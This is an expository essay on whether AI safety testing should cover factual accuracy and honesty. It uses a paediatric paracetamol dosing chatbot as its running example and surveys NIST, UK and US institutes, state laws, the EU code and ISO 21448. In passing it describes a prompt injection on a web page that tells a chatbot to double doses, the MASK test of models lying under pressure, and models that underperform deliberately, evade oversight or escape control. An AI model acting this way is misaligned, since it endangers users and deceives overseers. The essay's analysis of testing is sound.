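# Whether AI safety testing should also cover truthfulness and correctness

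## What tests of safety, security, accuracy and truthfulness each ask

In AI safety testing, testers examine an AI system, before or after its release, for ways it could hurt people or help someone else hurt them. Developers test their own systems, and government institutes and outside auditors test some of them again. Many of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Such a program can resist every attack and refuse every dangerous request but still give a false answer to a plain question. Testers disagree about whether they should also test for false answers, partly because people use "safe", "accurate", "truthful" and "reliable" almost interchangeably, though each property requires a different test.

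### One question put to four tests

Suppose a parent asks a public chatbot, "My daughter is two and has a fever. How much children's paracetamol can I give her?" In Britain, the answer depends on the strength of the liquid paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US). The NHS advice page *Paracetamol for children (Calpol)* gives a dose of 7.5 ml for a child of two or three, up to four times a day and at least four hours apart. That dose is for the infant liquid, which has 120 mg of the drug in every 5 ml. The liquid for children of six and over has 250 mg in every 5 ml, so 7.5 ml of it contains 375 mg, the dose for a child of eight or nine, instead of 180 mg.

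A security tester acts as an attacker. The tester might edit a web page that the chatbot reads when it looks up medicines to include an instruction to double every dose, or might try to extract what other parents have typed. The chatbot passes if the attack doesn't change its behavior or expose any data. The test doesn't check whether the original dose was right.

A safety tester looks for harm to people. This includes posing as a dangerous user who wants to know how much of the syrup would injure a child, and seeing whether the chatbot helps. It also includes asking the parent's innocent question and checking whether the reply would put the child at risk, though some testers leave this out.

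An accuracy test needs a list of questions with agreed answers. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, gave nine dose calculations to 101 children's nurses and three language models in the summer of 2024. In one calculation, a doctor has ordered 300 mg of ibuprofen and the bottle has 100 mg in every 5 ml, so the answer is 15 ml. The nurses averaged 93%. Two of the models got all nine right and the third, a small one, got six, though all three models are now long out of date. A right answer scored 100 and a wrong one 0, so replies of 16 ml and 150 ml would both have scored 0.

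The honesty tester compares what the chatbot says with what it "believes", which a dose table can't show. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement, then ask it about the same fact three times without pressure. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts this belief counts as a lie, but an evasive reply does not. In the painkiller example, the pressure might come from a pharmacy chain that runs the chatbot and instructs it to say that the chain's expensive brand works faster than a cheap one of the same strength.

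Five imaginary chatbots would get these results:

| Chatbot | Security | Safety | Accuracy on doses | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right doses, but doubles them when a web page tells it to | Fails | Passes in ordinary use | Passes | Passes |
| Gives the right doses, and also tells a would-be poisoner how much to use | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Refuses every question about medicines | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
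| Has learned a wrong table, and recommends 7.5 ml of the stronger liquid for a two-year-old | Passes | Depends on the tester | Fails | Passes |
| Gives the right doses, but praises the expensive brand against its own neutral answer | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A safety tester who looks only for dangerous requests will miss the error in the chatbot with the wrong table. Nobody has attacked this chatbot or asked it for anything dangerous, and its wrong answer isn't deceptive. A tester who also asks the parent's question will catch the error.

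### Fit for use, or true to the specification

In engineering, validation means checking that a system is fit for its intended use, and verification means checking that it meets its written specification.

A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a developer specifies that a chatbot should answer questions about paracetamol with the volume in the NHS infant table for the child's age. A chatbot that replies "7.5 ml" to the parent of a two-year-old meets that specification. But a parent who also has an older child may be holding the stronger bottle, and the specification doesn't require the chatbot to ask. The two-year-old would then get about twice the right dose. Somebody should notice this problem during validation, because that stage tests the chatbot against its intended use, which is helping a parent to dose a child.

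Testers can therefore validate a system only for a particular purpose, and calling it "validated" without naming that purpose means very little. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends asking what exactly a claim of this kind asserts, what the testers actually measured, and whether the two match. For example, a high score on arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. By the same reasoning, a long record of resisting attacks supports the claim that the painkiller chatbot resists attacks, but it is no evidence that the doses it gives parents are correct.

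### The properties of an answer

Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that match a reference answer on a stated set of questions, so a score on nine dose calculations applies only to those nine. A test oracle is whatever the tester uses to judge whether an output is right. It can be a reference answer, a rule, an expert or another model. Here it is the NHS table, but sources differ even for a drug this common. According to *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children*, the maximum daily dose beyond the newborn period varies from 60 to 90 mg per kilogram of body weight.

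A truthful system doesn't assert what is false, whatever it "believes", while an honest system doesn't assert what it believes to be false. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, illustrate the difference with a system that reports either a bird or a plane. A truthful system reports a bird only when there is one, but an honest system may report a bird by mistake, as long as it believes there is one. Truthfulness can therefore be tested by comparing what the system says with the world, whereas testing honesty also requires finding out what the system believes. Ren and colleagues use a working definition of belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. This definition leaves open whether machines believe things in the human sense.

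Evans and colleagues add that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, but an honest system can still make false statements, as the chatbot with the wrong dose table does.

Neither property requires the chatbot to say anything. The one that refuses every question about medicines is perfectly truthful because it asserts nothing false, but it is useless to the parent. It lacks correctness, which means giving the output that the task or specification requires, including an answer when one is due.

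Reliability means giving the correct output every time, across repeated attempts and small changes of wording. The parent might write "two", "24 months" or "my toddler", and "Calpol" instead of "paracetamol". High average accuracy can hide unreliability. If a chatbot gets the dose right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that ten parents all get the right dose is about 60% (0.95¹⁰).

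Calibration is how closely a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a chatbot is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the doses it labels "90% sure" are right. A chatbot can be quite inaccurate and still well calibrated if its stated confidence is low enough to match its accuracy.

A hallucination is a fluent false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a dose attributed to a leaflet that does not exist. Ren and colleagues distinguish it from a lie, because a liar has to know that the statement is false. A hallucinated dose is therefore untruthful and lowers accuracy, but it is not dishonest in this narrow sense.

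### Where error and hazard overlap

Safety testing checks whether a system causes or enables harm to people, and security testing checks whether an adversary can misuse, manipulate or break into it. Both are defined separately from accuracy, but in practice the same sentence from a system can fall under more than one of these categories.

If a chatbot gets a film's release year wrong, the error harms nobody. If it gives the parent of a two-year-old the dose for an eight-year-old, it has made the same sort of error, but this one is also a hazard. The NHS tells parents to get medical advice after an extra dose because it can sometimes be dangerous. The direction of the error also matters. An eight-year-old who gets 7.5 ml of the infant liquid receives about half the proper dose and will probably just stay feverish for longer. An answer can also be hazardous without containing an error, as when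 a chatbot correctly tells a poisoner how much syrup to use.

So errors and hazards overlap, but neither set contains the other. Researchers' classifications reflect this. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test language models for safety, puts accuracy under general evaluation, beside fluency and reasoning. It puts truthfulness under safety evaluation and describes it as ensuring that the model generates factually accurate information. A wrong dose would belong in both categories. The meaning of "accuracy" also varies between tests. Ren and colleagues score it only on a model's neutral answers, so a model could lie under pressure throughout their test and still get a perfect accuracy score. Levin and colleagues marked whatever replies they got.

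### How NIST sorts the properties

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats these properties as distinct but related. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a set of voluntary guidelines for organisations that build or use AI, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Three of them bear directly on the painkiller question, and each has its own heading: "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". The other four are accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy protection, and fairness, with harmful bias managed.

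NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the same framework, takes most of its definitions from international standards. A system is safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". It is secure if its protections against unauthorised access and use preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability, and resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or at least fail gracefully. Validation confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST puts both accuracy and robustness (holding up in varied circumstances) under "valid and reliable". It defines accuracy as closeness to the true values "or the values accepted as being true", which allows a test to use the best available oracle even if it is imperfect.

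Under this scheme, a wrong dose is primarily a failure of validity. But NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics, and NIST calls it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. NIST also warns that deploying inaccurate systems creates and increases risk, and it calls a system undesirable if it is secure, private and transparent but inaccurate. It sets no pass mark, leaving metrics and thresholds to human judgment, and it expects organisations to weigh the characteristics by context because all seven rarely apply in every setting. The framework can therefore be cited to support including accuracy in a safety test, since validity is part of the base, or keeping it out, since validity and safety have separate headings.

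The framework dates from 2023, and NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The chapter on trustworthiness does not mention misinformation, so the instruction does not affect its definition of accuracy. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's name for AI of every kind. According to *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), a report for the trade site ISSSource, the draft keeps the core attributes and overall structure of the first version, stays compatible with it, and gives new attention to generative AI and to agents (systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions). The comment period runs to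 8 February 2027, so the 2023 list is still the latest finished version.

### The scope problem

A company that tests its own product can put every property on one checklist. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes separate requirements before release for usefulness, factual grounding, safety and security, and robustness, along with running costs and business value. Under these rules, a company would not release a support assistant that handles more queries without human help but more often cites sources that do not support its answers. The company sets the requirements to suit its own business and can change them.

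A public body that tests other people's systems, or writes the rules for those who do, faces the scope problem of deciding which properties every system must be tested for before it can be called validated.

There are three main positions on what safety testers should check. The narrowest is that they should check security and severe harm, but not whether ordinary answers are true. A broader one is that factual errors are themselves safety failures, so testers should look for them too. The third is that testers should check whether a system is honest and states its uncertainty properly, rather than whether its answers are true.

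Supporters of these tests disagree on four questions. Can testers check for truth the way they now check for safety, when reference answers are often hard to find? Will accuracy improve without regulation because developers build better models? Do wrong answers cause the kind of serious harm that safety rules exist to prevent? And if a government requires accurate output, who decides what is true?

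## The case for testing only security and severe harm

The narrowest proposal is that a public tester should look only for weaknesses that attackers could exploit and abilities that could help someone kill many people or wreck essential systems. It would leave the quality of ordinary answers to the companies that sell AI systems and the people who buy them. Several governments have written remits of this kind. Their documents rarely argue for the limit at length, but the case for it depends on five premises. Officials state some of these openly and only imply others through their choices.

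### Why severe harm needs a public tester

If a chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent, most of the victims will be strangers who never used the chatbot. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and competition does little to reduce it because neither the buyer nor the seller bears it. The damage is also permanent. Makers of cars and toys can recall a product after the first few injuries, but nobody can recall a pathogen, or a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Somebody therefore has to test for these harms before release, and customers have little reason to do it.

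Ordinary errors can also permanently harm third parties, which undermines this premise. In the painkiller example, the parent chose to use the chatbot, but the two-year-old would suffer the overdose, and a large enough overdose of paracetamol can destroy the liver. Small harms also add up. To take invented numbers, suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the model has 500 million users and its wrong answers kill one in ten million of them each year, those errors cause fifty deaths a year. A defender of the narrow view can reply that the fifty deaths would come one at a time, so doctors and courts could notice the pattern and force a correction, while the attack would come without warning. That is a good reason to test for the attack first, but it justifies leaving the wrong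 answers untested only if somebody would in fact trace the deaths to the chatbot.

The second premise is that buyers notice ordinary errors and can switch. A firm whose AI assistant miscounts invoices will find out when its books don't balance, and will then change supplier. Developers know this and compete on accuracy, so a public tester would mostly repeat work that developers already pay for. They have much less commercial reason to refuse to help a poisoner, because a poisoner who gets that help has no reason to switch.

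This works well for errors that buyers can see. But the parent asked about the dose because she didn't know it. If the chatbot tells her to give half the proper amount and the fever passes anyway, she will never learn that the dose was wrong. Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them. Medical treatment is a standard example, and governments license doctors partly for this reason. A hospital that buys a dosing assistant, unlike the parent, can employ a pharmacist to check the answers. So the premise is plausible for software that crashes and for expert buyers, but weak for advice to the public.

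Skilled evaluators are also scarce. To judge whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work, a tester needs someone who knows how such weapons are made, and often needs secret information to compare the instructions with. In the United States, a taskforce on the national-security risks of AI draws on the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST. Anyone with an answer key can mark questions about history, so assigning these specialists to that work would be wasteful.

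However, most of the people who could test ordinary accuracy are not the specialists needed to test security and severe harm. Levin and colleagues, for example, did not need a weapons chemist for their dosing test. Testing accuracy as well would therefore take money, computing time and management attention, but it would not necessarily use up the rarest expertise. The shortage of specialists is a good reason to give accuracy testing to a separate team or agency, but not to leave accuracy untested.

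### Why adding accuracy might do damage

Supporters of a narrow scope also argue that widening it would make the tests worse. Suppose a tester scores a model on nine sets of factual questions and one set of requests for help with weapons, then publishes the average. The old model gets 70 on each factual set and 95 for refusing the weapons requests, so its average is 72.5. The new model gets 90 on each factual set but only 60 on the weapons requests, so its average is 87. A reader who sees only the averages will conclude that the more dangerous model is the safer one. The worry is realistic because researchers have found that scores on many "safety" tests largely track general capability.

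The two aims conflict on some questions. For example, accuracy testers want a model to explain correctly how nerve agents are made, while testers looking for severe harm want it to be unable to explain this, or at least to refuse.

The obvious remedy is to publish separate results. NIST's framework already lists validity, safety and security separately, and testers don't have to average them. A narrow verdict can mislead people too. If a government institute announces that a chatbot has passed its safety tests, many parents will assume that someone has checked the medicine doses it gives. An institute with a narrow remit therefore has to keep explaining what it didn't test.

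The last premise is that a state tester should not rule on truth. A government that can hold back a system for making false statements might also press its developer to favour statements that suit the government, and many political questions have no answer that all sides accept. This objection is much weaker for a table of drug doses, which a public health service in Britain already publishes. Weapons testers also make factual judgments, since an evaluator who reports that a model's recipe for a toxin would work has judged the recipe to be correct.

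These premises don't all support the same conclusion. Externalities, market pressure and the shortage of evaluators are reasons to test for severe harm first, but a tester with more money and staff could then add accuracy tests. Only the worries about a blurred verdict and official truth are reasons to exclude accuracy tests whatever the budget. Both are serious, but a tester could address much of the first by publishing separate scores and much of the second by testing only facts that experts agree on. The case for testing severe harm first is therefore considerably stronger than the case for testing only severe harm.

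### Testing bodies with a security remit

A government that gives a testing body a narrow remit may believe that nobody should have to test accuracy, or only that this body shouldn't. Official documents often don't make clear which.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the new name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which comes close to the premise about official truth. The release does not list factual accuracy as either a task or an exclusion.

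The change may have been smaller than the new name suggests. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) gave the same examples of serious risk ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. The remit also goes beyond criminals and hostile states. In a statement of the same day, the government warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That would cover a model that escapes its operators' control, but probably not one that is merely wrong about paracetamol. The change drew complaints, though the experts in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* were worried about bias.

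The US AI Safety Institute at NIST became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's new term for AI. The second change did not alter the core of its remit. Both the founding statement from the US Department of Commerce and NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, direct the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Neither text includes the accuracy of ordinary answers among the centre's tasks. Developers take part voluntarily.

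The centre does measure how good models are, but for other reasons. Its remit includes comparing the capabilities of American and foreign systems and reporting on international competition, and in 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST reports that the centre is also consulting until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for example in planning an attack. High capability can therefore count as a strength in one of the centre's reports and a danger in another, which supports the argument for keeping the two verdicts separate.

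The centre must also look for "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems. This task fits the narrow view less well, because it is hard to do without deciding that some of a model's answers are false or slanted. When the centre evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it counted how often they repeated inaccurate claims that the Chinese Communist Party favours. So a US government body already judges the truth of some political statements, at least when the model is foreign.

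President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower still. It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order bars reading these provisions as authority for compulsory licensing. It requires officials to benchmark only cyber capabilities and doesn't mention factual accuracy.

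The order's stated reason for restraint is to avoid stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". This reason is separate from the five premises and would count against any compulsory test, including one for bioweapons. Outsiders also can't see how officials have applied the order. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

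### Laws that start from the size of the disaster

California's SB 53, which the state enacted on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for assessing and managing "catastrophic risk", and to summarise the results when they release a new model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines that risk in two steps. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage to property. The model must also contribute to it in one of three ways:

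- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot told 60 families in different towns the wrong dose and 60 children died, the deaths would probably not count as a single incident. Even if they did, a wrong answer to a parent's question isn't one of the three routes. The law also excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators added that exemption while narrowing the bill's definitions.

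SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, but this rule does not cover the models' output. The law also requires developers to publish a model's intended uses, but they need not report how well the model performs in those uses. Validation in the engineering sense would require them to report this.

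New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows the same approach. The bill legislators passed that June set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The harm had to come through the same four kinds of weapons, or through a model's own conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it. Hochul and the legislature then agreed on amendments that brought the act closer to California's, though New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and California usually gives them 15 days. The act sets no standard for the accuracy of a model's answers.

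The European Union covers a wider range of risks. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must always assess four risks listed by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, in broader categories that include public health, fundamental rights and the well-being of society, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

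The drafters originally put violations of fundamental rights on the core list, then moved them to the second group in the third draft. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they did so because other companies can build a general-purpose model into products that its developer knows nothing about, and the drafters thought those companies should be responsible. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, and it is perhaps the best argument for leaving accuracy out of tests on general-purpose models. The developer can't know whether its model will end up writing poems or advising parents, and accuracy at one doesn't predict accuracy at the other. But this is an argument about who should do the testing. It implies that a company that turns the model into a children's medicine chatbot should test the doses, and the AI Act does set accuracy duties for systems it classes as high-risk.

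The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives accuracy a small place. An appendix lists a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliability among the model features that can give rise to systemic risk, so developers have to consider false answers, but only as a possible cause of much larger harm. The glossary also defines deception as behaviour that will "systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition doesn't require intent, so read literally it would cover a chatbot that has learned the wrong dose table and misinforms every parent who asks. However, the glossary's examples are about models that evade oversight, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test.

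The code's incident rules cover more than its four compulsory risks. If a developer learns that its model's involvement led to someone's death, directly or indirectly, it must tell the authorities within ten days, or within 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. It must later send them an analysis of the causes that describes the outputs that contributed. The regulator could therefore learn of a fatal wrong dose through an incident report even if nobody had tested the model on doses before its release. California's threshold is much higher, since a single death from a wrong answer would not count as a "critical safety incident" there.

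### Controls that companies check themselves

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company runs internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent committee of the board oversees the process. The accord creates no new legal duties.

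The first layer sets the subject of the other three. According to the text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, companies must monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that the models don't hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. None of the four layers covers the accuracy of answers. However, "alignment" is open to interpretation, because it usually means that a model does what its developers intend, and many researchers would count honesty as part of that.

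The outside auditors assess only whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is closer to verification than to validation. An auditor could confirm that a company's filter for chemical weapons works as designed without asking whether the company should also have had a filter for medical errors. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies could include accuracy in those standards, but the accord does not require it.

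The accord is the clearest case of a government leaving quality to companies and their customers. Its signatories make each company responsible for developing its technology in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes this as industry self-regulation and quotes Trump's praise for "tremendous self-policing". But the accord doesn't settle whether accuracy belongs in safety testing, since the signatories left open the possibility of later laws and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

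### A hazard list that somebody chose

Like governments, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that produces standard tests for AI, had to decide where safety testing stops in order to build a safety benchmark. In April 2024 its working group published version 0.5, which named 13 categories of hazard but had test questions for only seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons of mass destruction, suicide and self-harm, and hate. The group left the other six, which included specialist advice, defamation and elections, for later. Version 0.5 was a trial, and MLCommons warned people not to use it to judge whether a system was safe.

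MLCommons replaced it in December 2024 with AILuminate, which tests 12 categories: the original seven plus defamation, privacy, intellectual property, sexual content and specialist advice, which includes advice on health, law, finance and elections. The painkiller question therefore falls within the benchmark's scope, but the graders judge whether a reply breaks the rules for its category and don't check the dose against a reference table. Truth matters more directly for defamation, because a damaging statement about someone has to be false to count.

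General factual accuracy has never been a category, so a chatbot that refuses every question about medicines would do very well in the specialist advice category.

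## The case for treating factual errors as safety failures

A company could comply with California's SB 53 and the White House accord while its chatbot told parents to give two-year-olds the dose for an eight-year-old. Supporters of a broader scope think no tester should call that chatbot safe. They argue that people act on chatbots' answers, and that with so many users, even a rare error will injure some of them. Errors can therefore hurt people without an attacker or a malicious user, and a tester who ignores them will eventually certify an unsafe product.

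### Harm from systems that do not work

This argument is older than ChatGPT. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues criticized scholars and policymakers for assuming that AI systems work. Debates about fairness, misuse and runaway machines all started from this assumption, which they thought was often false. The paper opens with a Michigan program that falsely flagged more than 20,000 unemployment benefit claims as fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

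Raji and colleagues studied how AI systems fail, using a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies compiled by journalism professionals. They kept the 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the failure of a supposed AI system had caused the harm, and sorted the causes into four groups. Some systems are built for impossible tasks, such as predicting criminality from a face. Others have engineering flaws, break down after release in conditions their developers didn't plan for, or do less than the seller claimed. In a breakdown after release similar to the painkiller question, someone asked Google what to do when having a seizure. The language model behind the search handled negation so badly that it presented a list of things not to do as advice.

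These cases show that such harm happens, but not how often. The database collects failures, so nobody can use it to work out what share of AI systems fail, or whether they do worse than whatever they replaced. Many of the examples are also programs that officials or companies used to make decisions about people, who couldn't ignore the result the way a parent can ignore a chatbot. Raji and colleagues also thought that worries about very capable AI were premature. That view is harder to defend now, because in 2025 an AI agent finished in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The rest of the argument still holds, because a model that is dangerous when a hacker uses it can still be unreliable for a parent.

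Raji and colleagues want companies to assess how well a system works, and publish its limits, before deploying it on a mass scale. Regulators have to weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, they argue, but a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh, and existing consumer law already applies to it. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive.

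That reasoning applies to a fraud detector that falsely accuses thousands of people, but it doesn't settle the case of a chatbot that gives 99 parents in 100 the right dose, because the chatbot clearly works and has real benefits. Raji and colleagues accept that no model can handle every rare case, and say they are concerned with more basic failures. To argue that safety testing should cover the chatbot's remaining errors, supporters of a broad scope also need the point about scale.

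### From an error rate to a number of injuries

If a billion people each ask a chatbot one health question a month, it will give 12 billion answers a year. At a 1% error rate, 120 million of those answers will be wrong. Most will do no harm, because the error is trivial or the user ignores it. But if one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to an injury, the chatbot will contribute to 12,000 injuries a year. If developers cut the error rate to 0.1%, it would still contribute to 1,200 injuries a year.

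All these numbers are invented, and the one in 10,000 is by far the hardest to replace with a real one. A tester can measure an error rate with a list of questions, but has to track people afterwards to learn what they did with the answers. There is some evidence that people defer to automated judgments even when they have the power to question them. Raji and colleagues describe a case in which the company that ran English tests for British visa applicants used voice recognition to look for cheating. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began to cancel visas. Experts later disputed the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, there were between about 340 and 10,000 false accusations. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals against an automated cut in disability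 benefits felt they had no authority to question the figures. None of these officials was using a chatbot, but a worried parent using one at three in the morning is probably no more sceptical than they were.

When many people rely on the same model, they also get the same errors. A pharmacist who misremembers the dose table for children endangers the customers of one shop, and another pharmacist will probably get it right. A model with a wrong table gives the same wrong dose to every parent who asks, and asking again doesn't help. But its developer can correct every copy at once, which nobody can do for pharmacists.

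The sum leaves out the people the chatbot helps. Without it, some of the parents who got a wrong dose would have guessed, and might have guessed worse, so a chatbot that contributes to 12,000 injuries could still prevent more injuries than it causes. This is a good argument against banning the chatbot but a poor one against testing it, since a product that does more good than harm can still have a defect its maker could fix.

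### A safety standard for cars with nothing broken

Carmakers have already had to decide whether poor performance is a safety matter. Their older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, for instance because of a burnt-out component or a software bug. It is based on the assumption that a car is safe if everything works as intended, but a car that uses cameras and algorithms to interpret the road can misread it even when nothing is broken.

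The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) therefore wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It defines this kind of safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These can be in the specification, if the designers failed to provide for something, or in performance, if the technology isn't good enough at its task. ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

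One of ISO's examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The system has no fault in the older sense, but its accuracy is low. In ISO's account, particular circumstances on the road trigger this weakness and the car behaves dangerously. This leads to harm only if somebody is in a position to get hurt and nobody regains control in time.

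Developers who follow the standard identify these hazards and decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by using traffic statistics to set a limit on accidents per kilometre. They then improve the system or restrict its use, test it in known dangerous scenarios, look for new ones, and keep monitoring the cars on the road. They also have to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free assistant steers. ISO observes that overconfidence in a system can lead to misuse.

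Most of these ideas carry over to the painkiller chatbot:

| ISO's concept | Example for a car | Counterpart for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Performance insufficiency | The braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle | The chatbot has learned a wrong dose table |
| Insufficiency of specification | The designers left uncommon road signs out of the specification | The designers never required the chatbot to ask which bottle the parent has |
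| Triggering condition | The circumstances in which the sign looks like a vehicle | The parent writes "my toddler" instead of an age |
| Foreseeable misuse | The driver falls asleep | The parent gives the dose without reading the label |
| Acceptance criterion | At most one accident in a set distance | At most one dangerous dose in a set number of questions |

ISO covers cyberattacks in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, but lists them with poor perception in the same overview of safety-relevant topics. A carmaker can therefore give hacking to one team and poor perception to another, and still count both as safety work. Governments could divide chatbot testing in the same way.

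### Where a chatbot differs from a car

The comparison works best for a chatbot built for a single purpose. A pharmacy chain that builds a dosing assistant knows roughly what parents will ask, can list the answers that would hurt a child, and can set a limit on how often the assistant may give them.

A general chatbot has no fixed job, so its developer can't list every way its answers might injure someone. It might help with a fever, a tenancy dispute and a wedding speech within the same hour. Carmakers, by contrast, usually define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight. ISO 21448 also covers fully automated cars, whose domain is unlimited, but even those cars only drive, and the ways driving hurts people are well known.

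Carmakers can also use traffic statistics to set an acceptable level of risk. Chatbot testers have no such baseline, because no government counts injuries per million pieces of advice from any source. And unlike a car, which acts by itself, a chatbot has no effect until a person follows its answer. The user therefore has a chance to catch the error, though a parent is less likely to do so than a pharmacist.

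Developers can close part of the gap in testing by restricting use, as carmakers do. A general chatbot could refuse to give doses and send parents to a pharmacist, but it would then be no help to parents who needed an answer. A less drastic remedy is to test only the common uses in which a wrong answer could do serious damage. Some governments now recommend a similar approach.

### Official guides that put accuracy inside safety testing

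Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) avoids the problem of the general chatbot by testing finished applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports on a pilot that paired 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. It explains this focus on applications by noting that most work on AI testing has dealt with the safety of the underlying models and less with the reliability of the products built on them.

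The guidance that followed, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), is voluntary and covers five risks: "hallucination and inaccuracy", biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA calls inaccuracy a safety risk only when the correctness of an answer "has real-world implications", as in medicine and law. It says a hallucination would probably matter little in a poetry app but could cause real harm in a medical chatbot.

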